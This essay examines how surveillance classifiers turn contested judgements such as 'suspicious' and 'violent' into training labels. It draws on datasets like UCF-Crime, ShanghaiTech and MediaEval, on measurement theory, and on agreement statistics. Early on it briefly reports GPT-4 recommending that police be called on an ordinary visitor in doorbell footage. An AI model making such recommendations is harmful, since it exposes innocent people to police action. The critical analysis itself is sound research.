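# How "Suspicious" and "Threatening" Become Training Labels for AI Classifiers

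## What it means to turn a judgement into a label

Surveillance classifiers are programs that sort video, sound or text into categories such as "normal", "violent" or "suspicious", usually so that a guard, a shop or a police force can focus on the few cases that need attention. Developers train most of them on many examples that people, called annotators, have already sorted. The category an annotator assigns to an example is its label.

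In a clip from a doorbell camera, a stranger waits at a front door, looks at some papers and leaves. An annotator could give this clip at least five labels.

| Label | What the annotator has to settle | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Did the person stand at the door for a while? | Descriptive |
| Loitering | Did the person stay without a good reason? | A judgement in the form of a description |
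| Suspicious | Does the behaviour justify doubt about the person? | Mostly normative |
| Possible theft | Might the papers belong to someone else? | Descriptive, with a judgement about how much doubt is enough |
| Call the police | Should someone send for the police? | Normative |

A descriptive label records an answer to a factual question, such as whether a person tried a door handle, while a normative label records a judgement, such as whether the police should come. "Possible theft" is more descriptive than it may seem, because the papers either belonged to the resident or did not, even if the footage doesn't show which.

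"Loitering" is harder to classify as a description or a judgement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how language models settle ambiguous terms, uses Bell's phrase "descriptive masquerade" for a concept that passes as plain description while concealing a value judgement. Bell's example is obesity, and loitering also fits. An annotator can time how long someone stays, but few people would say that a courier who waits four minutes for a signature is loitering, because the word implies a judgement about who has business being there.

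*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) describes a real clip much like this one. Human annotators labelled it as a visitor waiting for the resident, while the language model GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening but that the police should be called. The researchers treated whether a crime was happening as a factual question, but wrote that there is no ground truth for whether to call the police.

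### How a classifier learns from labels

Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train and score a classifier. Training starts with a collection of clips, x₁ to xₙ, and a label yᵢ for each clip, say 1 for suspicious and 0 for not suspicious. The classifier is a function f with a large number of adjustable values inside it, and for each clip it produces a score between 0 and 1. A loss function ℓ measures how far that score lies from the label. The training procedure then adjusts the values a little, in whatever direction lowers the average loss,

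L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and repeats this many times. To test the result, developers run the classifier on clips that they held back from training and count how often its answers match the labels.

That formula includes the annotators' labels but no independent measure of suspiciousness. If the annotators had marked everyone in a hood as suspicious, the loss would fall as the classifier got better at detecting hoods. The classifier would also score well on the held-back test clips, because the same annotators labelled them.

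In *Detecting Suspicious Behavior*, Martínez-Mascorro, Ortiz-Bayliss and Terashima-Marín (2020) acknowledge that suspicious behaviour has no particular pattern or fixed set of actions, and that surveillance staff rely on personal interpretation to spot it. The researchers took their examples from videos of crimes. An observer watched each video to the end, then marked when the suspect unquestionably committed an offence and the earlier moment when the observer began to have doubts about the person. The researchers discarded everything from that earlier moment onwards. They used the remaining footage, which shows people who look like ordinary customers walking around a shop, as the "suspicious" class.

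A small neural network then learned to separate these clips from normal ones. The dataset held 1,278 clips in all and covered shoplifting, stealing, arson and abuse. The network's best configuration reached a balanced accuracy of 93.4%, which is the average of the share of suspicious clips it flagged and the share of normal clips it did not flag.

The network matched its labels well. But under the researchers' procedure, a human observer had not yet found anything to suspect in the footage labelled "suspicious". The label is closer to meaning "a crime follows in this video", which the observer knows only from having watched the rest. The network may have detected some early sign of intent, or it may have detected the kinds of camera, room or picture quality associated with crime videos. A balanced accuracy of 93.4% is compatible with either explanation.

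### Constructs, proxies and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' vocabulary for this gap into computer science. A construct is an abstract thing that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or, here, suspiciousness. Operationalization turns the construct into something people can observe and record. A proxy is an observable feature that stands in for the construct.

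Their simplest example uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which ranks an artist with a low income and a large inheritance too low. Other proxies do more harm. COMPAS, which scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition counts false arrests and misses every crime that leads to no arrest. Some American health-care programmes look for the patients with the greatest care needs by predicting who will cost the most. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with the same past needs because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

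Surveillance has its own proxies, such as raised arms for aggression or minutes spent at a doorway for loitering. But people also raise their arms to celebrate, as a football crowd does when the home side scores.

Construct validity is the degree to which measurements capture the construct they are supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects. Applied to a classifier for suspicious behaviour, these become questions that a developer could ask:

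- Face validity: do the clips that the classifier flags look plausible to a sensible viewer?
- Content validity: which understanding of "suspicious" do the labels follow, and do they take in everything relevant to it and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with other measures of suspiciousness that someone has already validated?
- Discriminant validity: do the scores track something else, such as clothing or skin colour?
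- Predictive validity: do the scores relate to relevant facts that played no part in the labels?
- Hypothesis validity: do the scores support what researchers already have reason to believe about suspicious behaviour?
- Consequential validity: what happens to people when someone acts on the scores?

Measuring accuracy on held-back clips does not answer any of these questions. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from that kind of test. They also warn that convergent validity can be falsely reassuring. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and the correlation would hide the fault that the tools share. Two suspicion classifiers trained on the same labels would likewise agree because of their shared training, whether or not the labels were valid.

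The scheme is still in use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade text. The habit it was meant to correct also persists. According to Gautam's *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025), researchers who work on language regularly build datasets and metrics for concepts such as "bias" and "reasoning" without defining them.

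A better classifier does not fix the errors caused by a missing definition. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, separate mistakes in a definition from mistakes in applying it. They compared four codebooks, the written instructions that researchers use to label news reports, and found four different definitions of "protest". One requires at least three participants and excludes events where protesters turn violent. Another sets no minimum and includes violence. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows is therefore a protest under one codebook but not under another, and each label is correct under its own codebook. In simulations, a more accurate language model gave less variable estimates of how common protests were, but the bias from an incomplete definition did not change.

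Halterman and Keith also noticed that human annotators used to make researchers clarify vague instructions by asking, for example, whether strikes count or how many people must be present. A language model given only the word "protest" produces plausible labels without asking. The definition still affects the labels a model produces. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three language models label the same texts under two competing definitions. Across six concepts, a change of definition altered more labels on average than a mere rewording did.

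### Contested and thick concepts

Halterman and Keith limit their argument to tasks in which a complete codebook gives every document one correct label. Labelling documents as "suspicious" is probably not such a task, and two ideas from philosophy help explain why.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) compares the sentences "This picture is painted in oils" and "This picture is a work of art". People who disagree about the first agree on what the terms mean, and could settle the matter by inspecting the paint. People who disagree about the second may be disagreeing about what counts as art. Gallie calls a concept like art "essentially contested", meaning that its proper use involves endless disputes about what its proper use is, with respectable arguments on each side.

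Gallie illustrated the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no judges. The champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each has supporters who sincerely regard it as the true champion. He then set out seven conditions for a concept of this kind. The concept must credit some valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and its standards must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. The users must also know that others contest their use. The last two conditions, which distinguish a real contest from confusion, are that all sides accept the authority of some original example and that their competition plausibly helps to sustain its achievement.

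"Suspicious" meets some of these conditions easily. The judgement draws on where a person stood, for how long, at what hour and what they looked at, and people rank these factors differently. What counts as normal on a doorstep also changes, as it did when parcel deliveries became common. The concept fails the first condition as Gallie wrote it, because calling behaviour suspicious doesn't credit anyone with an achievement, though one could amend the condition to allow for negative appraisal. The requirement for an original example is a bigger obstacle, because no single case of suspicious behaviour has an authority that everyone accepts. It seems safer to call the concept contested in a weaker sense, meaning that people who all understand the word disagree about when it applies. That disagreement is enough to create the measurement problem. When a construct has several understandings, Jacobs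 and Wallach ask developers at least to state which one they are operationalizing.

People can disagree about how a word applies because they weigh its criteria differently, even if they share the same values. Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, replies to Gallie with the example of "painful", which Väyrynen argues is not an evaluative word. People who weigh duration and intensity differently can disagree about whether a day of long, mild pain was more painful than a day with short bursts of severe pain. Two annotators could differ in the same way over whether a man who stands at a door for ten minutes at noon is more suspicious than a man who peers through a window for five seconds at night. If they differ only in weighting, a developer can record duration, hour and action separately and lose little, but separate records will not settle a disagreement about whether a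 householder's unease is reason enough to mark a stranger as suspicious.

The second idea comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) used the name "thick" for concepts that describe and evaluate at once. Scanlon quotes Williams's examples: "coward, lie, brutality, gratitude". Their use depends on facts, since a person who faces danger calmly is not a coward. They also guide action, because calling an act brutal usually gives someone a reason to stop it. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" describe much less. "Threatening" is fairly thick. "Suspicious" is thinner, because it can apply to a very wide range of behaviour, but it still gives someone a reason to watch, to challenge or to call for help.

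Philosophers have long disputed whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated, which matters to anyone who wants to replace such a concept with a list of observable features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out John McDowell's argument that they cannot. If a concept were a neutral description plus an attitude, an outsider could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases without grasping why the community cares about it. McDowell thinks no outsider could. Someone with no feel for the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" would misapply it in unfamiliar cases. Other philosophers, including R. M. Hare, hold that description and evaluation are separate components, and our failure so far to write out the descriptive part does not refute them.

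A classifier that works from pixels is in roughly the same position as McDowell's outsider. If McDowell is right, it can reproduce the labels on familiar kinds of clip but should fail on new kinds. If it kept matching competent people's labels on clips unlike any in its training data, that would be some evidence against him.

### Agreement between annotators and errors in alarms

For a contested concept, the annotators are in effect the measuring instrument, so developers need to know whether two of them give the same reading. Raw agreement flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

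κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of clips on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose that two annotators label 100 clips.

| | B: suspicious | B: not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suspicious | 15 | 10 | 25 |
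| A: not suspicious | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 clips, so pₒ is 0.80. Each of them marks 25% of the clips as suspicious. By chance, both would choose "suspicious" on 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the clips and "not suspicious" on 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which makes pₑ 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 / 0.375, or about 0.47. Neither annotator marked anything suspicious in 65 of the 80 clips they agreed on. They agreed on only 15 of the 35 clips that at least one of them called suspicious.

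Kappa depends on how common the label is. If the annotators had agreed that 40 clips were suspicious and 40 were not, and split on 20 as before, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. A high kappa also does not prove that the labels are valid, since two annotators who both follow the rule about hoods will agree almost perfectly.

Once a classifier is in use, its errors can reach people as false alarms, which are alerts for events that did not occur. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can be very low even when a classifier does well on a test, because the events are rare. If a system caught 93.4% of suspicious clips and correctly passed 93.4% of the rest, on a street where one clip in a thousand is suspicious, then out of 100,000 clips it would raise about 93 correct alerts and about 6,600 false alarms, a precision of roughly 1.4%.

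That calculation works only if someone can say which alerts were correct. A second viewer can check the video to see whether a person tried a door handle, but can only offer another judgement about whether a person was suspicious. The count of false alarms for suspicious people will therefore depend on whose judgement the operator treats as ground truth.

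## How surveillance datasets define suspicious, violent and abnormal behaviour

In research on automated surveillance, the people who build a dataset usually make the judgements that serve as ground truth. Much of this research is in video anomaly detection, which trains models to mark abnormal stretches of video. Research groups in this field reuse one another's datasets for years. Anyone who trains a model on one of these datasets adopts its builders' decisions about what to collect, what to tell annotators and what to discard. Some builders count whatever is rare as abnormal. Others list crimes and accidents, write a test for annotators to apply, or ask experts for a score.

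### Rarity

To define abnormality by rarity, developers film a place, collect clips in which nothing unusual happens, and train a model on those clips alone. Anything in the test footage that does not resemble them counts as abnormal. One common technique trains a network g to compress each frame x and rebuild it. The anomaly score is the rebuilding error,

a(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖²,

which adds up the squared differences between the frame and its copy. A network that has practised only on people walking should rebuild walkers well and cyclists badly, so a cyclist gets a high score.

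*A Revisit of Sparse Coding Based Anomaly Detection in Stacked RNN Framework* (Luo, Liu and Gao, 2017) introduced ShanghaiTech Campus, a standard dataset of this type. According to SVIP Lab's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*, it has 13 scenes, 130 abnormal events and more than 270,000 training frames. Annotators marked the abnormal events down to the pixel. The review *Multimedia Datasets for Anomaly Detection* (Kumari, Bedi and Saini, 2021) lists 330 clips with only normal behaviour and 107 that mix normal and abnormal. Developers usually train on the normal clips and test on the mixed ones, so what counts as abnormal depends on what they leave out of training.

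Researchers often stage unusual events because waiting for them to happen on their own takes a long time. Kumari and colleagues list ShanghaiTech among the datasets with acted events. In such datasets, someone had to decide what abnormal behaviour looks like before telling the actors what to do.

*A Large Scale Urban Surveillance Video Dataset for Multiple-Object Tracking* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2019) states that abnormal behaviours are usually those that rarely appear in the videos, though it concedes that abnormal behaviour suffers from "vague definitions". The anomalies in its test include running, jumping and cycling. The training material for this test was 45 sequences of 200 frames, or about six minutes of video. For other tasks, the same dataset has a class called "riding", which covers people on bicycles, motorcycles and scooters. Riders make up more than a tenth of all annotated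 objects, and 41% in one sequence. The test therefore treats cycling as abnormal even though it is ordinary in the footage as a whole.

Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) note in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* that the anomalies in an older dataset filmed on walkways include skaters, cyclists and wheelchairs. Those labels are correct if "abnormal" means only that the training clips contain nothing similar. They do harm when an operator reads an alert as a sign of danger, because a wheelchair user could trigger an alert on every visit. Martínez-Mascorro and colleagues warn that a small group meeting in the street, or a person waiting for someone, may be unusual without being suspicious, and that preventive action against such people could be discriminatory or even illegal.

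An advantage of defining abnormal behaviour by its rarity is that the definition can vary by place. Running is common in a park and uncommon in a bank, and a model trained separately on each could reflect that. But Sultani and colleagues object that nobody can collect every normal behaviour, and that changes in a scene's appearance over a day are enough to cause many false alarms.

### A list of crimes and accidents

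Sultani and colleagues built UCF-Crime as an alternative, and it became the most commonly used dataset in the field. It contains 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours. Half are normal, and the other half show one or more of 13 kinds of event: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, road accident, burglary, explosion, fighting, robbery, shooting, stealing, shoplifting and vandalism. They say they chose these classes because they have a significant impact on public safety, and give no other reason.

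Ten trained annotators with different levels of computer-vision expertise collected the videos. They searched YouTube and LiveLeak, a site for user-uploaded video, with phrases such as "car crash" and "road accident", then repeated the searches in French, Russian, Chinese and other languages using machine translation. They removed edited videos, pranks, compilations, news footage, hand-held footage and anything that did not come from CCTV. They also removed videos "in which the anomaly is not clear".

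The researchers discarded unclear videos before they divided the dataset into training and test sets, so the test contains no cases that they found unclear. Removing such videos from the training set is reasonable, because wrong labels make the network learn the wrong patterns, but removing them from the test set can inflate the classifier's score. Suppose that a classifier correctly labels 95% of clear events and 60% of unclear ones. It would score 95% on a test with only clear events, but would be right 84.5% of the time on a street where three events in ten are unclear, and the operator could not tell this from the test result. The discarded videos would also have been useful evidence of where people disagree about what counts as a crime.

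Some of the videos that survived this selection are not clear to a new viewer. *SAVCHOI* (Mittal, Ghosal and Bansal, 2022) includes plain summaries of 300 UCF-Crime videos. Its sample summary from the burglary class describes a man in a helmet who comes to the door of a house, tries several times to unlock it, fails and leaves, which would also fit a resident with the wrong key. For *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), new annotators classified the abnormal videos and judged some of them normal. One shows a person putting clothes into a bag and walking out of the frame, and another shows a person taking boxes from a doorway. Liu and colleagues accept that the videos show crimes but think that nobody could tell from the footage without prior knowledge. The original collectors had that knowledge because they had found each video by searching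 for a crime.

"Arrest" is an odd entry on the list because an arrest is a police response to a suspected offence. The public-safety reason does cover it, and a filmed arrest may well include a struggle. In the example that Mittal and colleagues summarise, two men arrive on a bike and one tries to get into a building. Officers stop him, he fights them, and they arrest him. The label covers the attempted entry, the fight and the officers' work, so a model could learn to give high scores to police uniforms. The label also depends on the officers' judgement. A wrongful arrest would count as an example just as a lawful one would, and Jacobs and Wallach identified the same fault in COMPAS's use of arrests to measure reoffending.

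The list makes most sense as a set of events that a control room would want to know about. Explosions and road accidents belong on it even though they may involve no suspect. Later researchers have used the dataset for other purposes. Mittal and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort video summaries into "suspicious" and "non-suspicious", which they treated as equivalent to criminal and non-criminal. Their suspicious examples came from UCF-Crime summaries and a university's crime alerts, and most of their other examples described everyday activities. A person who behaves oddly but commits no crime does not clearly belong in either group.

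Sultani and colleagues were themselves cautious about strict categories. They wrote that abnormal behaviour is subjective, varies from person to person and does not lend itself to labels of 1 and 0. Their model therefore learns a ranking. It divides each video into segments and compares the highest-scoring segment of an abnormal video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one:

ℓ = max(0, 1 − max f(aᵢ) + max f(nⱼ)).

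Here aᵢ are the segments of the abnormal video, nⱼ are those of the normal video, and f gives each segment a score. The full loss adds two terms that favour scores that change smoothly and stay low for most of the video. Training pushes the highest score in the abnormal video above the highest score in the normal one. Annotators only need to record whether a video contains an anomaly, which saves a great deal of work, but their labels do not identify which segment is anomalous or why. If abnormal videos tend to come from dim car parks, giving dim car parks a high score will lower the loss.

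The start and end times of each event in the test videos are averages of the times that several annotators marked. If one annotator marked the start of a theft at ten seconds and another at thirty, the ground truth would put it at twenty, which neither of them chose.

Researchers who find a definition unworkable can also replace it with a list. *Not only Look, but also Listen* (2020) introduces XD-Violence, a large set of videos from films and the web. The paper quotes the World Health Organization's definition of violence, which requires the intentional use of force or power, includes threats, and counts psychological harm and deprivation as possible results. It then says that no sufficiently general definition of a violent event exists, and that annotators need a clear reference to reduce ambiguity. The dataset instead uses six classes: abuse, car accident, explosion, fighting, riot and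 shooting. These are easier to recognise, but most car accidents are not intentional, and a verbal threat does not obviously fit any class.

### A written test of violence

MediaEval, an initiative that sets shared tasks for research groups, tried to keep and write down a general definition of violence. It used mostly Hollywood films, but its organisers recorded their changes of mind in unusual detail. The violence task came from Technicolor, an entertainment-technology company that wanted to help parents choose films by showing them the most violent moments first.

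The organisers aimed to be as objective as possible in the first edition, in 2011. *A Benchmarking Campaign for the Multimodal Detection of Violent Scenes in Movies* (Demarty, Penet and colleagues, 2012) defined violence as "physical violence or accident resulting in human injury or pain". One senior annotator marked the violent segments, a second reviewed them, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

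The definition produced some strange labels. A slap in the face counted as violent, and so did surgery without anaesthesia, because it causes pain. A dead body covered in wounds and blood did not count, because the act that caused them was not on screen. A shot fired to kill that missed did not count either. The destruction of a whole city counted on the reasonable assumption that people were inside, so annotators accepted injuries they could not see, although they had rejected the visible wounds on the dead body. Demarty and colleagues concluded that the definition needed further improvement.

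In 2013 the organisers kept the "objective" definition and added a "subjective" one. Demarty, Penet and colleagues (2013) explain in *The MediaEval 2013 Affect Task* that the earlier annotations did not match what parents needed. The subjective definition covers scenes that "one would not let an 8 years old child see" because of their physical violence.

Demarty, Ionescu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Violent Scenes Detection in Movies*, describe who labelled the films for violence. The regular annotators were single graduate students without children. The senior annotators were married lecturers with children, who reviewed the results from a parent's perspective. Panels with members from different countries settled the borderline cases. The two definitions of violence gave very different results for the same films.

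| Film | Share of running time labelled violent, objective definition | Same, subjective definition |
|---|---|---|
| *Léon* | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 8.6% | 26.0% |
| *Reservoir Dogs* | 11.6% | 34.4% |
| *Saving Private Ryan* | 12.9% | 34.5% |
| *Forrest Gump* | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| *The Wizard of Oz* | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| *Legally Blonde* | 1.0% | 0% |

The share fell in three of these films, whereas a looser threshold would have raised it in all of them. *The Wizard of Oz* presumably contains many small injuries that would not worry a parent. *Saving Private Ryan* has many scenes with dead people, which only the subjective definition includes. Part of the increase also arose because the annotators who used the subjective definition marked whole scenes, while the others marked individual actions.

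Research teams trained the same systems on both sets of labels, and most systems did better on the subjective ones. The organisers scored each system's 100 most confident detections by average precision, which is high when the shots labelled violent come near the top of the list. The best result was 0.55 for the objective definition and 0.69 for the subjective one, and one team's system rose from 0.32 to 0.69. Demarty and colleagues suggest that longer segments are easier to find, and that systems built to detect explosions and blood have difficulty detecting a push. The more common label also makes higher scores easier to get, because random guesses are right more often when more of the film is labelled violent.

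By the 2014 edition, the organisers had dropped the objective definition. Schedl, Sjöberg and colleagues justify this in *VSD2014* on the grounds that classifiers trained on the more objective definitions typically perform worse. This is a weaker reason than the one from 2013, because a category can be easy for a classifier to learn, as the rule about hoods would be, without being the one that parents need.

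The 2014 annotators, who worked in separate groups in China and Vietnam, also produced a list of decisions on borderline cases. They reversed two of the 2011 decisions by counting the aftermath of violence and failed attempts to kill as violence, and they counted cartoon violence too. They excluded pushing between footballers, violence against superhuman characters who feel no pain, and car crashes in which nobody is hurt. The one-sentence test would not have settled these cases, so in practice the list is part of the definition.

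The share of *Billy Elliot* labelled violent under the subjective definition fell from 4.8% in 2013 to 2.5% in 2014, and the share of the fifth *Harry Potter* film fell from 8.9% to 5.4%. The definition was worded the same way in both years, but the annotation procedure had changed.

A yes-or-no label also groups scenes that have little in common. *Detecting Violence in Video using Subclasses* (2016) uses a later MediaEval set of 10,900 clips from 199 films, of which fewer than one in twenty are violent. Because the definition of violence is subjective, the researchers relabelled the violent clips with ten subclasses based on their content. "Death" and "fight" seldom occurred together, so a classifier trained only on "violent" has to learn at least two quite different kinds of scene as a single class.

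### An expert score

*Transformer-Driven Multimodal Fusion for Explainable Suspiciousness Estimation in Visual Surveillance* (Yadav and Kumar, 2025) introduces USE50k, a dataset built to measure suspiciousness directly. It contains 65,500 still images from social media and surveillance footage, taken in places such as airports, restaurants, parks and railway stations. Each image has a suspiciousness score from 0 to 10, which Yadav and Kumar group into low (0 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). They excluded blurred and badly distorted images from the scoring experiment, which left about 65,000.

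An automatic tool drew boxes around people, faces, weapons and fire. Two experts then independently labelled body language as "normal" or "abnormal" and scored how suspicious the whole scene was, and a senior annotator resolved ambiguities. The paper does not report how often the two experts agreed. It gives no rule for choosing a 4 rather than a 7, for example, so another team could not repeat the scoring.

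Other models first reduce the scene to five numbers: counts of people, "suspicious emotions", weapons, fires and instances of abnormal body language. The final network receives only these numbers and a confidence value for each, and predicts the experts' score. Weapons and fires are descriptive categories, at least in principle, but the two behavioural inputs depend on "suspicious" and "abnormal", the very words that needed a definition. The emotion model sorts faces into seven expressions, including fear, anger and surprise, with no explanation of which ones count as suspicious. If fear counts as suspicious, a frightened victim would make the scene more suspicious. Software that infers emotions from faces also has a record of racially biased errors.

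Yadav and Kumar report an R² of 0.935 on validation images. R² compares the network's errors with those of a simple alternative that always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the experts' score for image i, ŷᵢ is the network's prediction, and ȳ is the experts' average score. A value of 0 means the network does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it reproduces every score exactly. The network reproduces these scores closely, with a typical error of about half a point.

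Like the training loss, this formula contains no independent measure of suspiciousness. If the experts had just added three points for each weapon and two for each fire, the network could still reach an R² near 1. To show that the score measures suspiciousness, the researchers would need independent evidence, such as matching ratings from other experts who had not seen the scores, or a record of what happened next in the scenes.

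The high R² may be a warning sign. Counts of weapons and fires do not distinguish a robber's gun from a police officer's, or arson from a restaurant grill. If the experts had often adjusted their scores for such differences, five counts could not have predicted the scores so well. Either such cases are uncommon in the dataset or the experts gave them little weight. The number of people has a moderate positive correlation with the predicted score, so a crowded station may receive a higher suspicion score than an empty one.

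Yadav and Kumar tried to explain what drives the score, but their analyses gave different results. In one, weapons account for 34% of the influence and body language for 29%; in another, weapons account for 16% and body language for 50%. The difference matters to anyone who has to justify an alert, because a guard can check whether a person had a weapon, but calling the person's posture abnormal adds little to the original judgement.

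### Footage from before the offence

Martínez-Mascorro and colleagues label footage "suspicious" when a crime occurs later in the same video. An earlier study applied this method to shoplifting and reached 75% accuracy. The group then extended it to three other crimes, using videos from UCF-Crime.

Two people could walk around a shop in the same way and receive opposite labels because one later stole something and the other paid. A guard who received an alert would see only an ordinary customer, and could not check whether the alert was right until a crime took place.

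It is unclear whether the network detected early signs of intent or only learned to recognise crime videos. The experiment used clips reduced to 80 × 60 pixels. At that size, a person who fills a quarter of the picture's height is 15 pixels tall, which is too small to show a glance or a hand in a pocket, although it might still show an unusual path around a room. The network was also much worse at telling the crimes apart. Its best balanced accuracy was 68.9% when choosing among the four crimes and normal behaviour, compared with 93.4% for the two-way choice. This gap could result from a general manner shared by people who are about to commit different crimes, or from recording conditions that crime videos have in common.

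A fair test would compare the future thief with other customers in the same shop, on the same camera. UCF-Crime does not allow this because it has no pairs of normal and abnormal videos from the same scene. Liu and colleagues found the same gap in XD-Violence and the newer MSAD dataset.

### When the place predicts the label

Liu and colleagues used ShanghaiTech to test how much this gap matters, because its cameras recorded both normal and abnormal behaviour in the same places. They rearranged the clips to imitate a dataset collected from the web, so that the training set showed only normal behaviour in scenes 1 to 6 and only abnormal behaviour in scenes 7 to 10. They trained an existing anomaly detector, PEL, on these clips and tested it in two ways. The easy test used normal and abnormal clips from scenes 11 to 13, which were not in the training set. The hard test reversed the training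 arrangement, using abnormal clips from scenes 1 to 6 and normal clips from scenes 7 to 10.

| Test | Scenes with normal behaviour | Scenes with abnormal behaviour | AUC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11–13 | 11–13 | 94.55 | 0.38% |
| Hard | 7–10 | 1–6 | 16.35 | 44.10% |

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of abnormal frames that a model flags against the share of normal frames it wrongly flags, as the threshold for an alert moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect ranking therefore has an AUC of 100, and random scores give about 50. The false alarm rate in the table is for a fixed threshold of 0.5.

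An AUC of 16.35 is far worse than chance. In about five out of six comparisons between a normal and an abnormal frame, the model gave the normal frame the higher score. Random errors would not produce this result. The obvious explanation is that the model scored frames by location rather than behaviour. It had learned that scenes 7 to 10 were abnormal and kept scoring them that way when people there behaved normally.

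On the easy test, which used unfamiliar scenes, a model that had learned only places should have scored about 50, and this one scored 94.55. It had evidently also learned something about conduct, or at least about objects and movements that accompany abnormal events. But when the place suggested one label and the conduct another, the model usually followed the place. An ordinary test on new scenes does not reveal this reliance on place, and a fixed security camera films the same place every day.

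The experiment used one model, ten training scenes and an extreme arrangement of the clips, so Liu and colleagues asked whether more varied scenes would solve the problem. They took still frames from the abnormal training videos in UCF-Crime and used a video generator to produce 100 clips of normal behaviour in the same settings, because they could not film ordinary life there. One clip shows a cleaner walking around a place where the original video shows an explosion.

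The detector PEL had a false alarm rate of 0.5% on the original UCF-Crime test and 56.2% on the generated clips. Another detector, CLIP-TSA, went from 5.5% to 100%. Some of these alarms may be reactions to artificial video rather than to a familiar place, though the researchers checked the clips for realism. A comparison of two versions of a third detector, UR-DMU, suggests that the labels also contribute. The version trained only with labels for whole videos gave false alarms on 18.0% of the generated material, compared with 13.6% for the version trained with labels that marked when each event took place. At a stricter alert threshold of 0.8, the rates were 17.1% and zero, respectively.

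## How the wording of the labelling question changes the label

MediaEval's organisers changed the definition of violence along with the question when they stopped asking annotators about injury and asked what an eight-year-old should see. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) kept the definition fixed. They wrote four simple rules and compared two ways of finding violations, asking one group of annotators about the features that a rule mentions and another group whether something broke the rule.

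### An experiment with four invented rules

Each rule listed three features, and an object broke the rule if it had any of them. The researchers took the features from real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when annotators marked features |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
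| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets in apartments | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Annotators in the descriptive group answered yes or no for each of the three features without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Annotators in the normative group read the rule, judged whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each object.

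The descriptive group produced more "violation" labels than the other group in all four settings, so the two questions are not interchangeable. The last column of the table gives the average difference in percentage points. The gap was widest where people disagreed about what they saw. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of all the meals, and to 63.3% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the descriptive labels conflicted with the rest. In the comments setting, the only one with "threatening" in its rule, the groups gave significantly different labels to 3.5% of all the comments.

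For 11 of the 12 features, members of the normative group were less likely to report that the feature was present, so they were not simply noticing fried food and then letting the meal pass.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the descriptive group was harsher only because it did not know what the labels were for. They told a third group the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. This group's labels also differed significantly from the normative ones. In further checks on part of the data, labels did not differ significantly when annotators gave their verdict before rather than after marking the features, or when the question asked about compliance instead of violation.

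The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the normative group's verdicts. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The average drop in accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half the training data. On comments, using normative labels improved the smaller language model's accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from using a larger model, although the comment results varied a good deal between training runs.

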